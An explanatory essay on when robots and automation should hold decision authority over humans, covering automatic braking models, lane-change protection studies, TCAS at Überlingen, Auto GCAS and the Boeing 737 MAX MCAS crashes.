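# Robots with decision authority in human-robot teams: the ethical arguments for and against

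## What it means for a robot to have authority in a team

A human-robot team consists of at least one person and one robot that depend on each other to complete a shared task. Such teams work in factories, hospitals, vehicles, rescue operations and armed forces. In the simplest arrangement, a person decides and the robot carries out the decision. This is harder to defend when the robot's sensors detect things its teammates miss, or when it can react faster than any human. Someone then has to settle which team member makes which decisions, and engineers, philosophers and lawyers disagree about how to do that.

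Decision authority is the recognised power to settle what a team, or one of its members, will do. A robot arm strong enough to hold a door shut can control whether a nurse gets through, but it lacks authority because nobody has given it the standing to make that decision. A robot can also have authority without competence, as it would if a hospital mistakenly gave it the final decision on drug doses that it calculates badly.

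### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Ability means having the skill and resources (time, tools, information) to perceive a situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out. Control means actually steering events. Authority is permission to act, and it covers both controlling a task and changing who controls it. A driver who can switch off cruise control at any moment has the authority to change who controls the speed, even while the car is controlling it. Responsibility is a duty before the event to see that something goes well, and a duty afterwards to account for what happened.

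A common design principle is that responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability, because it is unfair to blame people for what they had no power to decide and unwise to give power to someone who cannot use it well. Designers sometimes break this principle on purpose. For example, a car brakes by itself in an emergency because the driver would react too late, yet the driver may still be able to override the braking.

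A flight in Colorado shows how the four can occur separately. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Garmin Autoland, an emergency system that can land an aircraft without human help, engaged automatically, chose an airport near Denver, flew there, landed and stopped on the runway. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), this was the system's first activation in service, and both pilots were still able to fly. The aircraft's operator said that the crew chose to leave Autoland on because of cloud, ice, mountains and the unexplained loss of pressure, and was ready to take back control.

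Both the crew and the machine could fly the aircraft, and the machine had control. Its designers had given it the authority to start without the crew's approval. The crew kept the authority to stop what it had started, but only on an all-or-nothing basis. Responsibility stayed with the pilot in command. The federal rule that the company invoked, eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes that pilot directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" over it.

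This reading depends on the operator's own account, and an operator has reason to present its crew as in charge throughout. The account has some support from a pilot in another aircraft, who told AIN that he had heard one of the crew on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through a mask. Autoland's automatic broadcasts kept announcing "pilot incapacitation", which misled anyone listening about who aboard could still make decisions.

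### Four senses of robot autonomy

People often call a robot autonomous as though that gave it authority. In 2009 Schermerhorn and Scheutz, in *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, separated four things that researchers meant by the word:

- The robot works outside a person's direct control, doing a job that a human used to do.
- The robot follows orders, but the orders leave the steps open. Told to be somewhere by 18:00, it finds its own route.
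- The robot uses its capabilities to pursue its goals, and no one else intervenes in how it decides to pursue them.
- The robot appears autonomous to the people around it, whatever its software does.

One robot can fit all four descriptions at once. The third bears most directly on authority, because a robot that fits it does not obey commands automatically. Obeying is one of its goals, but it weighs that goal against others and decides for itself whether to follow a command. In the software that Schermerhorn and Scheutz used, each goal's priority is its importance (expected benefit minus costs) multiplied by its urgency, which grows as a deadline approaches. When a mission goal outranks obedience, the robot pursues the mission goal, as it did in an experiment they ran with ten students. On their account, how far such a robot goes along with commands varies, while its autonomy stays the same.

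They also write that a robot of this kind never really gives up its authority to act on its own decisions. That wording confuses the robot's ability to act on its decisions with permission to do so. In their opening example, a robot has worked out how to rescue a failing mission, but the team leader's order would wreck it. The robot could warn the leader, comply, or carry on with its own plan. Its software determines which it does, but only the team's agreement, a law, or an employer's rule would amount to authority in the sense of a recognised power.

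### Five kinds of authority

An invented example can show what a robot might have authority over. A rescue team is searching a half-collapsed apartment block. Vera leads the team, Tomas is a paramedic, and Idris works the hydraulic jacks. Their robot runs on tracks and has a camera, a gas sensor and a strong arm.

The most limited kind of authority is choosing how to carry out an order. Vera sends the robot to search the second floor, and it takes the east staircase because the west one is blocked. Vera still sets the goal, but the robot's choice can bind other people. If its route runs through the corridor where Tomas is treating someone, Tomas has to move.

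A robot with authority to refuse may decline a human order but may do nothing else to oppose it. For example, Vera orders a robot to cut a pipe. The robot's sensor detects gas, so the robot reports the reading and does not cut the pipe. Vera loses the robot's help, but she can still fetch a saw and cut the pipe herself.

A robot has more authority if it can take over when a human fails to act, because it takes on the person's task without their agreement. Suppose Idris is minding a jack that holds up a concrete slab. The pressure drops, an alarm sounds twice, Idris does nothing, and the robot pumps the jack. To do this well, the robot has to judge both the state of the jack and why Idris hasn't acted, since he may have seen the gauge and decided to wait.

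A robot can also block a human's action. Suppose Tomas, who has not heard about the gas, reaches for the switch of an electric saw, and the robot cuts the power. Unlike an inattentive Idris, Tomas has made a decision, and the robot stops him from carrying it out. Blocking is a form of override, which means any case in which a robot blocks, replaces or acts against what a human is doing or has ordered.

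A robot has the most authority when it can direct what humans do. For example, a rescue robot has the only current map of victims and structural cracks in a damaged building. It tells Tomas, a human teammate, to leave his patient and go to the third floor, and the team's rules require him to go. If the rules let him ignore the instruction, it would be advice, no matter how good the map was.

The kinds of authority are ranked from lowest to highest by how much the robot's decisions affect what people themselves do, not by how dangerous they are. A robot's refusal at the wrong moment can kill someone, while software that schedules lunch breaks directs people but does little harm. A robot can also have a higher kind of authority without the lower ones. For example, a warehouse could let a machine assign jobs to staff without giving it the power to refuse anything.

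### Sharing, trading and the loop

Control of a task can pass between a human and a computer while the work is under way. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) starts from definitions by Sheridan and Verplank (1978). Human and computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. For example, a driver shares control with a steering wheel that applies guiding forces while the driver steers, and trades control with adaptive cruise control, which keeps the distance to the car ahead until the driver resumes.

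Either the human or the machine may start a trade of control, depending on the system. A driver can hand over control by pressing a button, whereas emergency braking activates by itself and overrides the driver. With a speed limiter that cuts engine power, however, the driver keeps driving and the car blocks only speed above the limit.

In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction* (2015), Jiang and Arkin argued that a team has mixed initiative only when each member may intervene and seize control from the other. Eight of the sixteen systems they classified failed this test, although their designers had described them as mixed-initiative. In a planner for Mars rovers, for instance, the user triggered every planning operation. When a robot could seize control, it was usually control of its own motion, to avoid a collision. One design went further and let the robot take over goals, plans or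 execution, for example when body sensors suggested that the operator was panicking, but the human had priority if the two conflicted.

Policy documents often use another set of terms to describe a person's role in a machine's decisions. The Spanish government portal datos.gob.es (2026) defines four of them. With a human in the loop, a person validates or corrects every decision, as when a doctor confirms each possible tumour that software finds on an X-ray. With a human on the loop, the machine acts and a person can step in, as when a bank's system blocks a suspicious payment and an analyst can reverse the block. With a human out of the loop, the machine runs without direct intervention, like the climate control in an office building. With a human in command, people set the rules and limits within which the machine operates.

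These labels describe a person's position but not their influence. A doctor who confirms every finding without looking is in the loop but has no influence on the decision. Human oversight is the broader term for arrangements that let a person monitor, correct or stop a machine's decisions. Some writers call for a stricter standard, meaningful human control, which requires that the system's behaviour respond to human reasons and be traceable to a person who understands the system.

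Engineers also describe automation by level, most often on a ten-step scale that goes back to Sheridan. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 4 the machine suggests one action, at level 5 it acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action in time. From level 7 upward it acts without waiting for the human, and the levels differ in whether it informs the human afterwards. At level 10 it ignores the human altogether. The scale is useful for describing who does the work at a given moment, but it is a poor guide to authority, because someone who is doing none of the work can still have the authority to change who does it. The King Air, for example, flew itself at one of the higher levels, but its crew could have taken back control at any time.

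### Robots with authority at work

Taking over is the kind of authority with the clearest current example, Garmin's Autoland. By October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft carried the system, as Daleo reported in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (2026), and it had one recorded activation outside testing. A single landing is very little evidence of how reliably it would perform in others. Autoland also has authority to choose how to carry out an order. A passenger who presses its button is in effect only ordering it to land, and the system picks the airport and flies the approach.

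The closest evidence on robots refusing, blocking and directing comes from written requirements, which record what designers and regulators want from robots and may differ from what robots do on the job. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers, then tried their categories on 448 more. One requirement lets operators reconfigure a robot only within its safety and performance limits. This implies a narrow power to refuse, since a setting beyond those limits should have no effect. Another requires a robot that exceeds a safety threshold to make a protective stop or an avoidance manoeuvre, or to ask the operator to take control. If the operator had ordered the motion, the stop blocks it. A third requires the system to indicate whether a human or the machine should perform an operation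 at a given time. This comes close to directing people, though the requirement does not specify who draws up the schedule.

In these documents, people generally make the final decision. Mavridou and colleagues found that when something fails, the robot detects the fault and may enter a safe mode by itself, a person typically chooses the response, and both carry it out. They treat human override as the final layer of control. The specialists they interviewed questioned the assumption that control flows mainly from human to robot, and pointed to situations of error, uncertainty or time pressure in which a robot has to guide a person or temporarily take over from one. Few of the requirements cover situations where authority would shift. Of the 448 in the second collection, four concerned override and shutdown, and one concerned recovery from failure.

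### Three ethical questions

Disputes about all five kinds of authority come back to three questions: who decides better, who has the right to decide, and who is responsible for the result. Evidence on reaction times, error rates and what each member can perceive can largely answer the first. Evidence of skill does not settle the second, because a person can be the best judge of a matter and still have no right to decide it. A doctor might know which treatment would help a patient most, but may not impose it on a competent adult who declines. On the third question, the law gave one person in the King Air both the final say and the responsibility, whoever was flying. A team that lets its robot cut the power to a paramedic's saw has separated the two, and it needs to know beforehand who will be responsible if there turns out to have been no gas and the patient under the slab dies waiting.

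## The argument for letting a machine take over in an emergency

Many engineers who design automation for aircraft and cars argue that a person must always have the final say, because people are responsible for safety and a machine can misread a situation. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic gives this principle some legal backing by requiring that every driver "shall in all circumstances have his vehicle under control". Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argued that whether the principle is correct depends on the context, and that in some emergencies a machine should take control without asking.

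Inagaki and Sheridan's argument starts from the ways people fail. A driver's situation awareness can fail because the driver doesn't notice that the car ahead is slowing, misunderstands what it means, or doesn't foresee what will happen next. Even a driver who understands everything may be unable to avoid a collision with only half a second left. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that it is wise to blame that driver for the crash merely because the driver had all the authority.

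They considered two kinds of mistake. In the first, the driver fails to do something that the situation requires, such as braking when the car ahead slows sharply. In the second, the driver does something that the situation rules out, such as moving into a lane where a faster car is coming up from behind. In both cases the car could warn the driver, or it could act. If it acts, the computer takes control on its own initiative, and for a while the driver is not in command.

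If the computer never made errors, acting would be better than warning a person, because people sometimes ignore warnings and always need time to interpret them. Real computers make errors, so Inagaki and Sheridan worked out the probabilities.

### A driver who fails to brake

The computer first classifies the traffic as safe or unsafe. If it classifies the traffic as unsafe, it checks whether the driver is braking. If it detects no braking, it either sounds a warning or applies the brakes.

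In Inagaki and Sheridan's notation, U means that the traffic is actually unsafe and S that it is safe. A means that the driver is taking action and NA that the driver is not. Quotation marks indicate the computer's classification, so P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer classifies the traffic as unsafe when it is unsafe.

Suppose the traffic is unsafe and the driver is not braking. A warning prevents an accident only if the computer detects the danger, detects that the driver is doing nothing, and the driver then initiates an action (IA) in response. If the computer's two checks fail independently of each other, the probability of prevention is the product:

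P("U"|U) · P("NA"|NA) · P(IA|warning)

If the car brakes by itself, the driver's response no longer matters and the last factor drops out:

P("U"|U) · P("NA"|NA)

Automatic braking always prevents at least as many accidents as a warning, because a warning also depends on the driver responding in time, and the probability of that is at most 1. If the computer detects danger with probability 0.98 and the driver's inaction with probability 0.99, and drivers respond to warnings in time with probability 0.7, then a warning prevents an accident with probability 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.7, or about 0.68. Automatic braking prevents one with probability 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.97. In 100 such emergencies, braking would prevent about 29 more accidents.

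The computer can also intervene when nothing is wrong. If the road is clear and the driver is rightly not braking, the probability of a mistaken intervention is P("U"|S) · P("NA"|NA), whether the car warns or brakes. A mistaken warning annoys drivers and may make them distrust the system, but sudden braking on a clear road can cause a rear-end crash. Inagaki and Sheridan were less worried about a computer that brakes because it has missed the driver's braking. A car can easily detect whether its driver is braking, and even if the computer missed it, the driver would only feel the car slow a little harder than expected.

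Designers can reduce false alarms by letting the computer collect more information before it classifies the traffic. The delay is worse for a warning system than for a braking system, because it uses up the time the driver needs to react. An automatic brake can therefore wait longer and be more accurate, an advantage that the formulas leave out.

### Adding the cost of mistakes

Inagaki and Sheridan described the harm of mistaken braking in words but did not weigh it against the accidents prevented. The calculation below extends their model by adding costs. It counts only checks made while the driver is not braking. Let q be the proportion of those checks in which the danger is real, C the harm of an accident, and D the extra harm of mistaken braking compared with a mistaken warning. On average, automatic braking is better than a warning if

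q · P("U"|U) · [1 − P(IA|warning)] · C > (1 − q) · P("U"|S) · D

The left side is the harm from accidents that braking prevents but a warning does not, and the right side is the extra harm from braking for no reason. P("NA"|NA) appears on both sides and cancels, so the comparison doesn't depend on how well the computer monitors the driver.

Suppose the danger is real in 1 of 10,000 checks and the computer mistakes safe traffic for unsafe traffic with probability 0.001. With the earlier values, the left side is 0.0000294 × C and the right side is about 0.001 × D. Braking is better only if an accident is more than about 34 times as bad as the extra harm of mistaken braking. This condition is easy to meet if the accident would probably kill someone and mistaken braking would usually just jolt the passengers, but harder if a heavy lorry is close behind.

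The result is sensitive to the assumed values. If false alarms were ten times as common, the threshold would rise to about 340. If drivers responded to 95 percent of warnings, it would be about 204, because there would be few accidents left for braking to prevent.

Real danger is so rare in this example that about ten of every eleven interventions would be mistaken, even though the false-alarm rate looks low. Drivers who hear that many false warnings will probably start to ignore them. If their response rate fell from 0.7 to 0.4, the threshold would drop to about 17. Automatic braking would then compare better with warnings, but only because the warnings had become less useful.

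### A driver who starts an unsafe lane change

For a lane change, the computer makes its checks in the opposite order. It first infers that the driver is about to change lanes, for instance from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks whether the other lane is clear. Inagaki and Itoh (2006), in *Driver Behavior Monitoring. Part I. Application to Adaptive Automation Implementation*, described a driver stuck behind a slow car who watches a fast car pass, then begins to pull out without noticing another fast car close behind.

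The computer can respond to this in three ways. It can sound a warning. It can apply soft protection, which stiffens the steering wheel but leaves the driver the final say, since the driver can push through the resistance. Or it can apply hard protection, which temporarily disregards the driver's steering. Inagaki and Itoh place both soft and hard protection at level 6.5 on an extended version of Sheridan's scale of automation, at which the computer tells the driver what it is going to do and does it immediately. Inagaki and his co-workers had added this level in the 1990s so that a machine could act quickly in an emergency without surprising people.

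In Inagaki and Sheridan's model, hard protection prevents an accident with probability P("A"|A) · P("U"|U). A warning or soft protection works only if the driver breaks off the lane change in response, so for these the product is also multiplied by the probability that the driver does so. Hard protection therefore prevents the most accidents.

Warnings, soft protection and hard protection all have the same probability of interfering with a safe lane change, P("A"|A) · P("U"|S). A driver can ignore a mistaken warning or push harder against soft protection, but hard protection prevents the lane change. Inagaki and Sheridan thought these mistakes would be difficult to eliminate. Engineers tend to accept extra false alarms to miss fewer dangers, and a gap that looks too small to one driver may be comfortable for a more skilled one.

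An intention is also harder to detect than a foot on the brake, so the computer will sometimes react to a lane change that the driver never meant to make. Protection then has an advantage over a warning, because the driver would hear a false warning but won't notice a stiffer wheel if they aren't turning it and the system makes no sound.

### Which interventions drivers accepted

*Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007) compared warnings, automatic action and no support in a driving simulator. Both kinds of support helped prevent accidents, and drivers' willingness to accept them depended on the situation. A second simulator study, *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008), found that warnings sometimes failed to keep drivers safe. Soft protection could also fail when drivers who were unsure what was happening reasoned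 wrongly about it.

In these experiments, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They did not fully accept hard protection against a lane change, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning did and the computer never made an error. Inagaki and Sheridan conjectured that people will let a machine do what they cannot do or have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it forbid what they want to do. They suggested soft protection as a solution, because it lets the driver take back authority from the computer.

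Drivers did not show the same reluctance in a later experiment. In *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change*, Itoh and Inagaki (2012) tested all three responses on drivers who were about to steer into a car in their blind spot. Hard protection prevented more collisions than soft protection, and drivers found it as acceptable as the other two. The blind spot may explain the difference, because a driver who could not have seen the other car has less reason to object than one who looked in the mirror and judged the gap safe.

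Drivers may also resist automatic interventions because they are surprised by them. Drivers in the 2007 study accepted automatic action as long as it could not surprise them, and Inagaki and Itoh reported that drivers did not always appreciate an intervention whose purpose they did not understand, even though it had greatly reduced accidents. If surprise is the main problem, a clearer explanation from the car could remove much of the resistance, but it would not help with drivers who understand the intervention and think the decision was theirs to make.

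### Testing the assumptions

The formulas assume that the computer's two checks fail independently, but this assumption hardly matters for braking. If the checks succeed with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99, the probability that both succeed is between 0.97 and 0.98, no matter how the errors are related.

It matters more for lane changes. Suppose the other lane is clear and the driver does not intend to move into it. The computer intervenes only if it gets both facts wrong, and Inagaki and Sheridan treat the probability of this as negligible. With assumed error rates of 0.05 and 0.001, it would be 1 in 20,000 if the errors were independent. But low sun might blind the cameras watching the driver and the road at the same time. If the rarer error occurred only when the other did, the probability would be 1 in 1,000, twenty times as high.

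The formulas also require known error rates that hold wherever the car is. Alzamili (2020), in *Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions*, tested what happens when a system meets a danger that it cannot detect. Forty-eight drivers used a simulator, half with soft protection and half with hard. Each met two situations that the system could handle and two that included a danger outside its limits. In one situation of the second kind, the system stopped a lane change because of a motorbike in the blind spot. The car ahead then suddenly stopped, which the driver could see but the system could not. Braking alone was almost never enough to avoid the car, so the driver had to steer.

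The table gives the number of crashes in 48 events for each type of protection.

| Situation and type of crash | Soft protection | Hard protection |
|---|---|---|
| Within the system's limits: vehicle in the next lane | 6 | 0 |
| Within the system's limits: car ahead | 1 | 3 |
| Outside the system's limits: vehicle in the next lane | 23 | 20 |
| Outside the system's limits: car ahead | 9 | 20 |

Hard protection eliminated side crashes when the system could detect the hazard. When it could not, drivers with hard protection hit the car ahead more than twice as often as drivers with soft protection. They could not steer around it because the computer controlled the wheels until three seconds after announcing that the first hazard had passed. Drivers also accepted hard protection more than soft protection within the system's limits, and less outside them. These results are good evidence for letting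 a driver overpower the machine, because the driver may have information that the machine lacks. However, soft protection allowed six side crashes that hard protection would probably have prevented.

The model also treats people's responses as fixed, but they change with experience. *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers’ Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System* (Muslim and Itoh, 2021) reports on 42 drivers who attended four weekly sessions. The system used hard protection when the other car was in the blind spot and soft protection elsewhere. Without support, drivers crashed in 77 of 168 dangerous lane changes. They crashed in 26 when they first used the system, 8 after studying an illustrated manual, and none after practical training.

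The change was especially large when a fast car approached from behind and the system applied soft protection. Drivers crashed in 21 of 42 such events without support and in 16 the first time they had it. Crashes fell to 7 after the first round of training and to 0 after the second. Every driver went through the sessions in the same order, though, so simple practice may explain more of the improvement than the training does, and few car owners will get a month of lessons in a simulator. Soft protection worked much better from the start when the other car was alongside and partly in view, cutting crashes from 8 to 0 in one such situation and from 13 to 1 in another. Hard protection was also less complete than the formula implies. On first use, drivers crashed in 9 of the 42 blind-spot events, probably because they still controlled the car's speed.

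Regulators in Japan had a different worry, that drivers would stop paying attention if a car performed every safety action for them. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, replied that this is unlikely for emergency braking. A driver rarely sees it work, gains nothing useful from the few seconds it operates, and would have no time to step in if it failed, so relying on it would risk death for no benefit. Inagaki offered no data, and the argument does not extend to systems such as adaptive cruise control, which drivers use every day and which free them to attend to other things.

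Finally, the model assumes that the person and the machine have the same goal. This is reasonable when a crash is seconds away, but less so in other kinds of teamwork. *Toward Initiative Decision-Making for Distributed Human-Robot Teams* (Jiang and Odom, 2018) simulated a remotely operated robot searching for ten disaster victims. The robot followed the operator's commands or took control depending on how much of the surrounding area the team had searched, whether it had found a victim, and whether the operator was searching locally or moving on. Across thirty runs, letting the robot take control significantly improved the results of a simulated novice, who moved at random, and a simulated intermediate operator, who moved at random half the time. It made no significant difference for a simulated expert, who knew where the victims were.

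Jiang and Odom's software was rewarded only for finding victims, and no real person took part in the study. In the rescue team from the earlier example, Vera might keep the robot in one room because she has heard knocking behind a wall. The software could not distinguish her from an operator who was wasting time, so it might drive the robot away.

### When to rely on a human override

Designers often answer worries about automation by pointing out that a human can take back control, but this helps only if the human is likely to do so. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, Banik and Hovakimyan (August 2026) derived a threshold for how likely the human must be to take back control. In their framework, the human has the higher authority, so the machine gets control from the human only if both agree. When the machine is in control, the human may override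 it, or the machine may ask the human to take over.

Let B be the expected saving if the human rather than the machine has control from now on. Let h be the cost to the human of taking over, such as the effort of switching attention, and let a be the cost of a request from the machine. Let p be the probability that the human goes through with an override that the machine has not requested.

Relying on an unrequested override brings an expected benefit of pB − h. An agreed handover brings B − h − a, because it is certain to happen but includes the cost of the request. The override is better than leaving the machine in control if B is greater than h/p. It is better than an agreed handover if B is less than a/(1 − p). Both conditions can hold only if h/p is less than a/(1 − p), which rearranges to

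p > h/(h + a)

In Banik and Hovakimyan's example, h is 0.3 and a is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 0.6. If the probability p that the human steps in is below 0.6, waiting for an unrequested override is never the best choice, however large the saving would be. Banik and Hovakimyan recommend that the system alert the operator in that case, or that designers make it easier to take over. They propose estimating p from how often the operator has intervened on earlier runs.

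In a simulation of a drone descending to a set altitude, the method's average score, which combined control performance with a penalty for switching, was 40.5 (lower is better). That was 6 percent lower than with the human always in control (43.2) and 11 percent lower than with the machine always in control (45.6). The paper's conclusion reports reductions of 35 and 47 percent, but these do not match its table of results. The worst score, 55.3, came from a simple rule that gave the human control whenever the drone was too far from its target, so handing control to a person just because something is going wrong can be worse than never switching.

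The human in this test was also simulated, and Banik and Hovakimyan chose the values of p themselves: 0.3 at the start, 0.7 during the descent and 0.4 near the end. The value of p does not show why a person holds back. An exhausted operator and one with good reason to trust the machine might both have a p of 0.3, and the method would recommend alerting both, although only the exhausted operator needs it.

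## What happened when machines could overrule pilots and drivers

The case for letting a machine take over in an emergency relies on assumptions about error rates and response times. Aircraft and cars have had such machines for years, and accident investigations and crash statistics show when such assumptions were right or wrong.

### The Überlingen collision

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which first alerts the pilots to nearby aircraft. If a collision becomes likely, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken command to climb or descend. TCAS cannot move the controls, so it has authority only if the rules require pilots to obey it.

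On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with a crew of two were approaching each other at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, describes the last minute second by second. One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft while a colleague rested, a practice the air navigation company had tolerated for years. The controller noticed the conflict too late to keep them the required distance apart.

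| Seconds before the collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts the crew to traffic | TCAS alerts the crew to traffic |
| 43 | | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS commands a descent, and the crew complies about two seconds later | TCAS commands a climb just as the crew starts to descend |
| 29 | | Controller repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledges it |
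| 22 | TCAS commands a faster descent | |
| 13 | Crew reports its TCAS descent to Zurich | |
| 8 | | TCAS commands a faster climb |

A copilot on the Tupolev, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft kept descending and collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

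The Tupolev's crew had been discussing the other aircraft on their TCAS display for more than a minute and a half before the first alert. The controller told them the Boeing was to their right when it was to their left. He gave both instructions before the Boeing's crew reported that they were following TCAS.

All the pilots had done TCAS training, but nobody in the Tupolev's crew had practised in the simulator exercises that rehearse a whole flight. BFU named the controller's late reaction and the crew's descent against the TCAS command as the immediate causes. According to a passage of the BFU report quoted by FlightGlobal, TCAS was designed so that pilots had only one correct response to a resolution advisory, which was to follow it. The rules did not clearly give TCAS this authority, and BFU found that the international rules, national rules and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly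 contradictory. International rules now put TCAS above the controller, according to *DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* on Code7700, a pilot's website.

A pilot's freedom to overrule a machine is useful when the pilot knows more, but the Tupolev's crew used it to follow a controller who knew less than the machine. TCAS had given the two crews opposite commands, and each command was safe only if the other crew did not move the same way. The Boeing's pilots followed theirs and died because the Tupolev's pilots did not. Letting individuals override a decision is therefore a poor fit when the decision works only if everyone follows it. However, one collision cannot show how often TCAS is right when a controller disagrees with it, because advisories that crews follow safely produce no accident reports.

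### Ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) goes further than TCAS by taking control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground and pulling it up. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command requires it to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. The pilot does not have to do anything, but Defence Blog notes that the system has an override, so a conscious pilot can take back control.

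Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). Air & Space Forces Magazine describes two pilots who became disoriented and died this way in the last two months of 2014, when the Air Force had just begun installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS).

Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who passed out from high acceleration during a flight. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft upright and flew it away from the ground. A warning would have been useless because the trainee was unconscious and could not respond.

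Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, the highest published count. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. Both counts are undated, and Lockheed Martin's probably includes a later rescue.

The rescue of an unconscious pilot is convincing evidence even as a single case, because the aircraft would almost certainly have crashed without the system. But the rescue counts come from the organisations that developed the system, and they leave out unnecessary activations and crashes that it failed to prevent. The laboratory states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of such crashes, but confirming that figure would also require the number of equipped aircraft that still hit the ground.

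The override poses little risk when the pilot is unconscious and cannot use it. It is riskier with a disoriented pilot, who might feel sure that the aircraft is level and cancel a correct recovery. Even so, a pilot who is flying low on purpose needs some way to stop a mistaken recovery.

The Air Force extended the system to the F-35 in 2019. Its research laboratory has also helped develop a version that avoids other aircraft as well as the ground. That version would make the kind of manoeuvre that TCAS leaves to pilots.

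### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), partly so that pilots of earlier 737s could switch to the MAX without simulator training. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted. If the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

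On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with 189 people aboard. Its left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, a stall warning shook the captain's control column from take-off, and MCAS pushed the nose down for about ten seconds after the crew retracted the flaps.

The captain countered MCAS by pulling back on the column and then using the electric trim, which moves the stabiliser. Using the trim also reset MCAS, which could push the nose down again five seconds later. The captain kept the aircraft under control through repeated activations, then handed over to the first officer without saying how much trim the aircraft needed. The first officer used too little trim. The pull on the column reached 103 pounds, well above the 75 pounds that regulations allow for short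 periods, but the aircraft still descended and everyone aboard died.

The pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the flight manuals and the training. They also had no alert for disagreement between the two sensors. Boeing had meant every 737 MAX to have that alert, but the software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not chosen. The crew saw conflicting speeds and altitudes and tried to complete a checklist for unreliable airspeed, which did not address the stabiliser.

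Pulling back on the column normally stops the stabiliser from pushing the nose down, but Boeing had designed the aircraft so that this did not work while MCAS was operating. The pilots could still have turned off the electric trim with a pair of cutout switches. A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before, used the switches and landed safely. It took them 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, and their captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log.

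Boeing's safety analysis assumed, in line with official guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air captain pulled on the column within two seconds of the first activation. But the captain was reacting to the force on the column without knowing its cause, so the fast reaction was not evidence that the pilots could stop MCAS.

The assumption about pilots also affected the choice of a single sensor. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, which may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours. A "hazardous" failure has to be rarer than once in 10 million, which generally requires a second sensor. KNKT estimated that angle-of-attack sensors on the 737 MAX had failed about once in a million flight hours. A single sensor was therefore reliable enough for a "major" failure but not for a "hazardous" one, and the "major" rating was correct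 only if pilots could reliably correct the failure.

The tests behind that rating were too mild. Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees at low speed, but its simulator tests of an unwanted activation went only to 0.6. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to correct each one fully.

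KNKT attributed the crash partly to software, but it also criticised the maintenance, the first officer's handling of the aircraft and the coordination between the two pilots.

After the crash, Boeing issued a bulletin directing pilots to the checklist for a runaway stabiliser, which includes the cutout switches. US investigators at the NTSB later pointed out that Boeing had given all 737 MAX operators information about MCAS by the time Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. One of the aircraft's sensors began giving false readings seconds after take-off. The engines stayed at take-off thrust, and the crew found it harder and finally impossible to oppose MCAS, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*.

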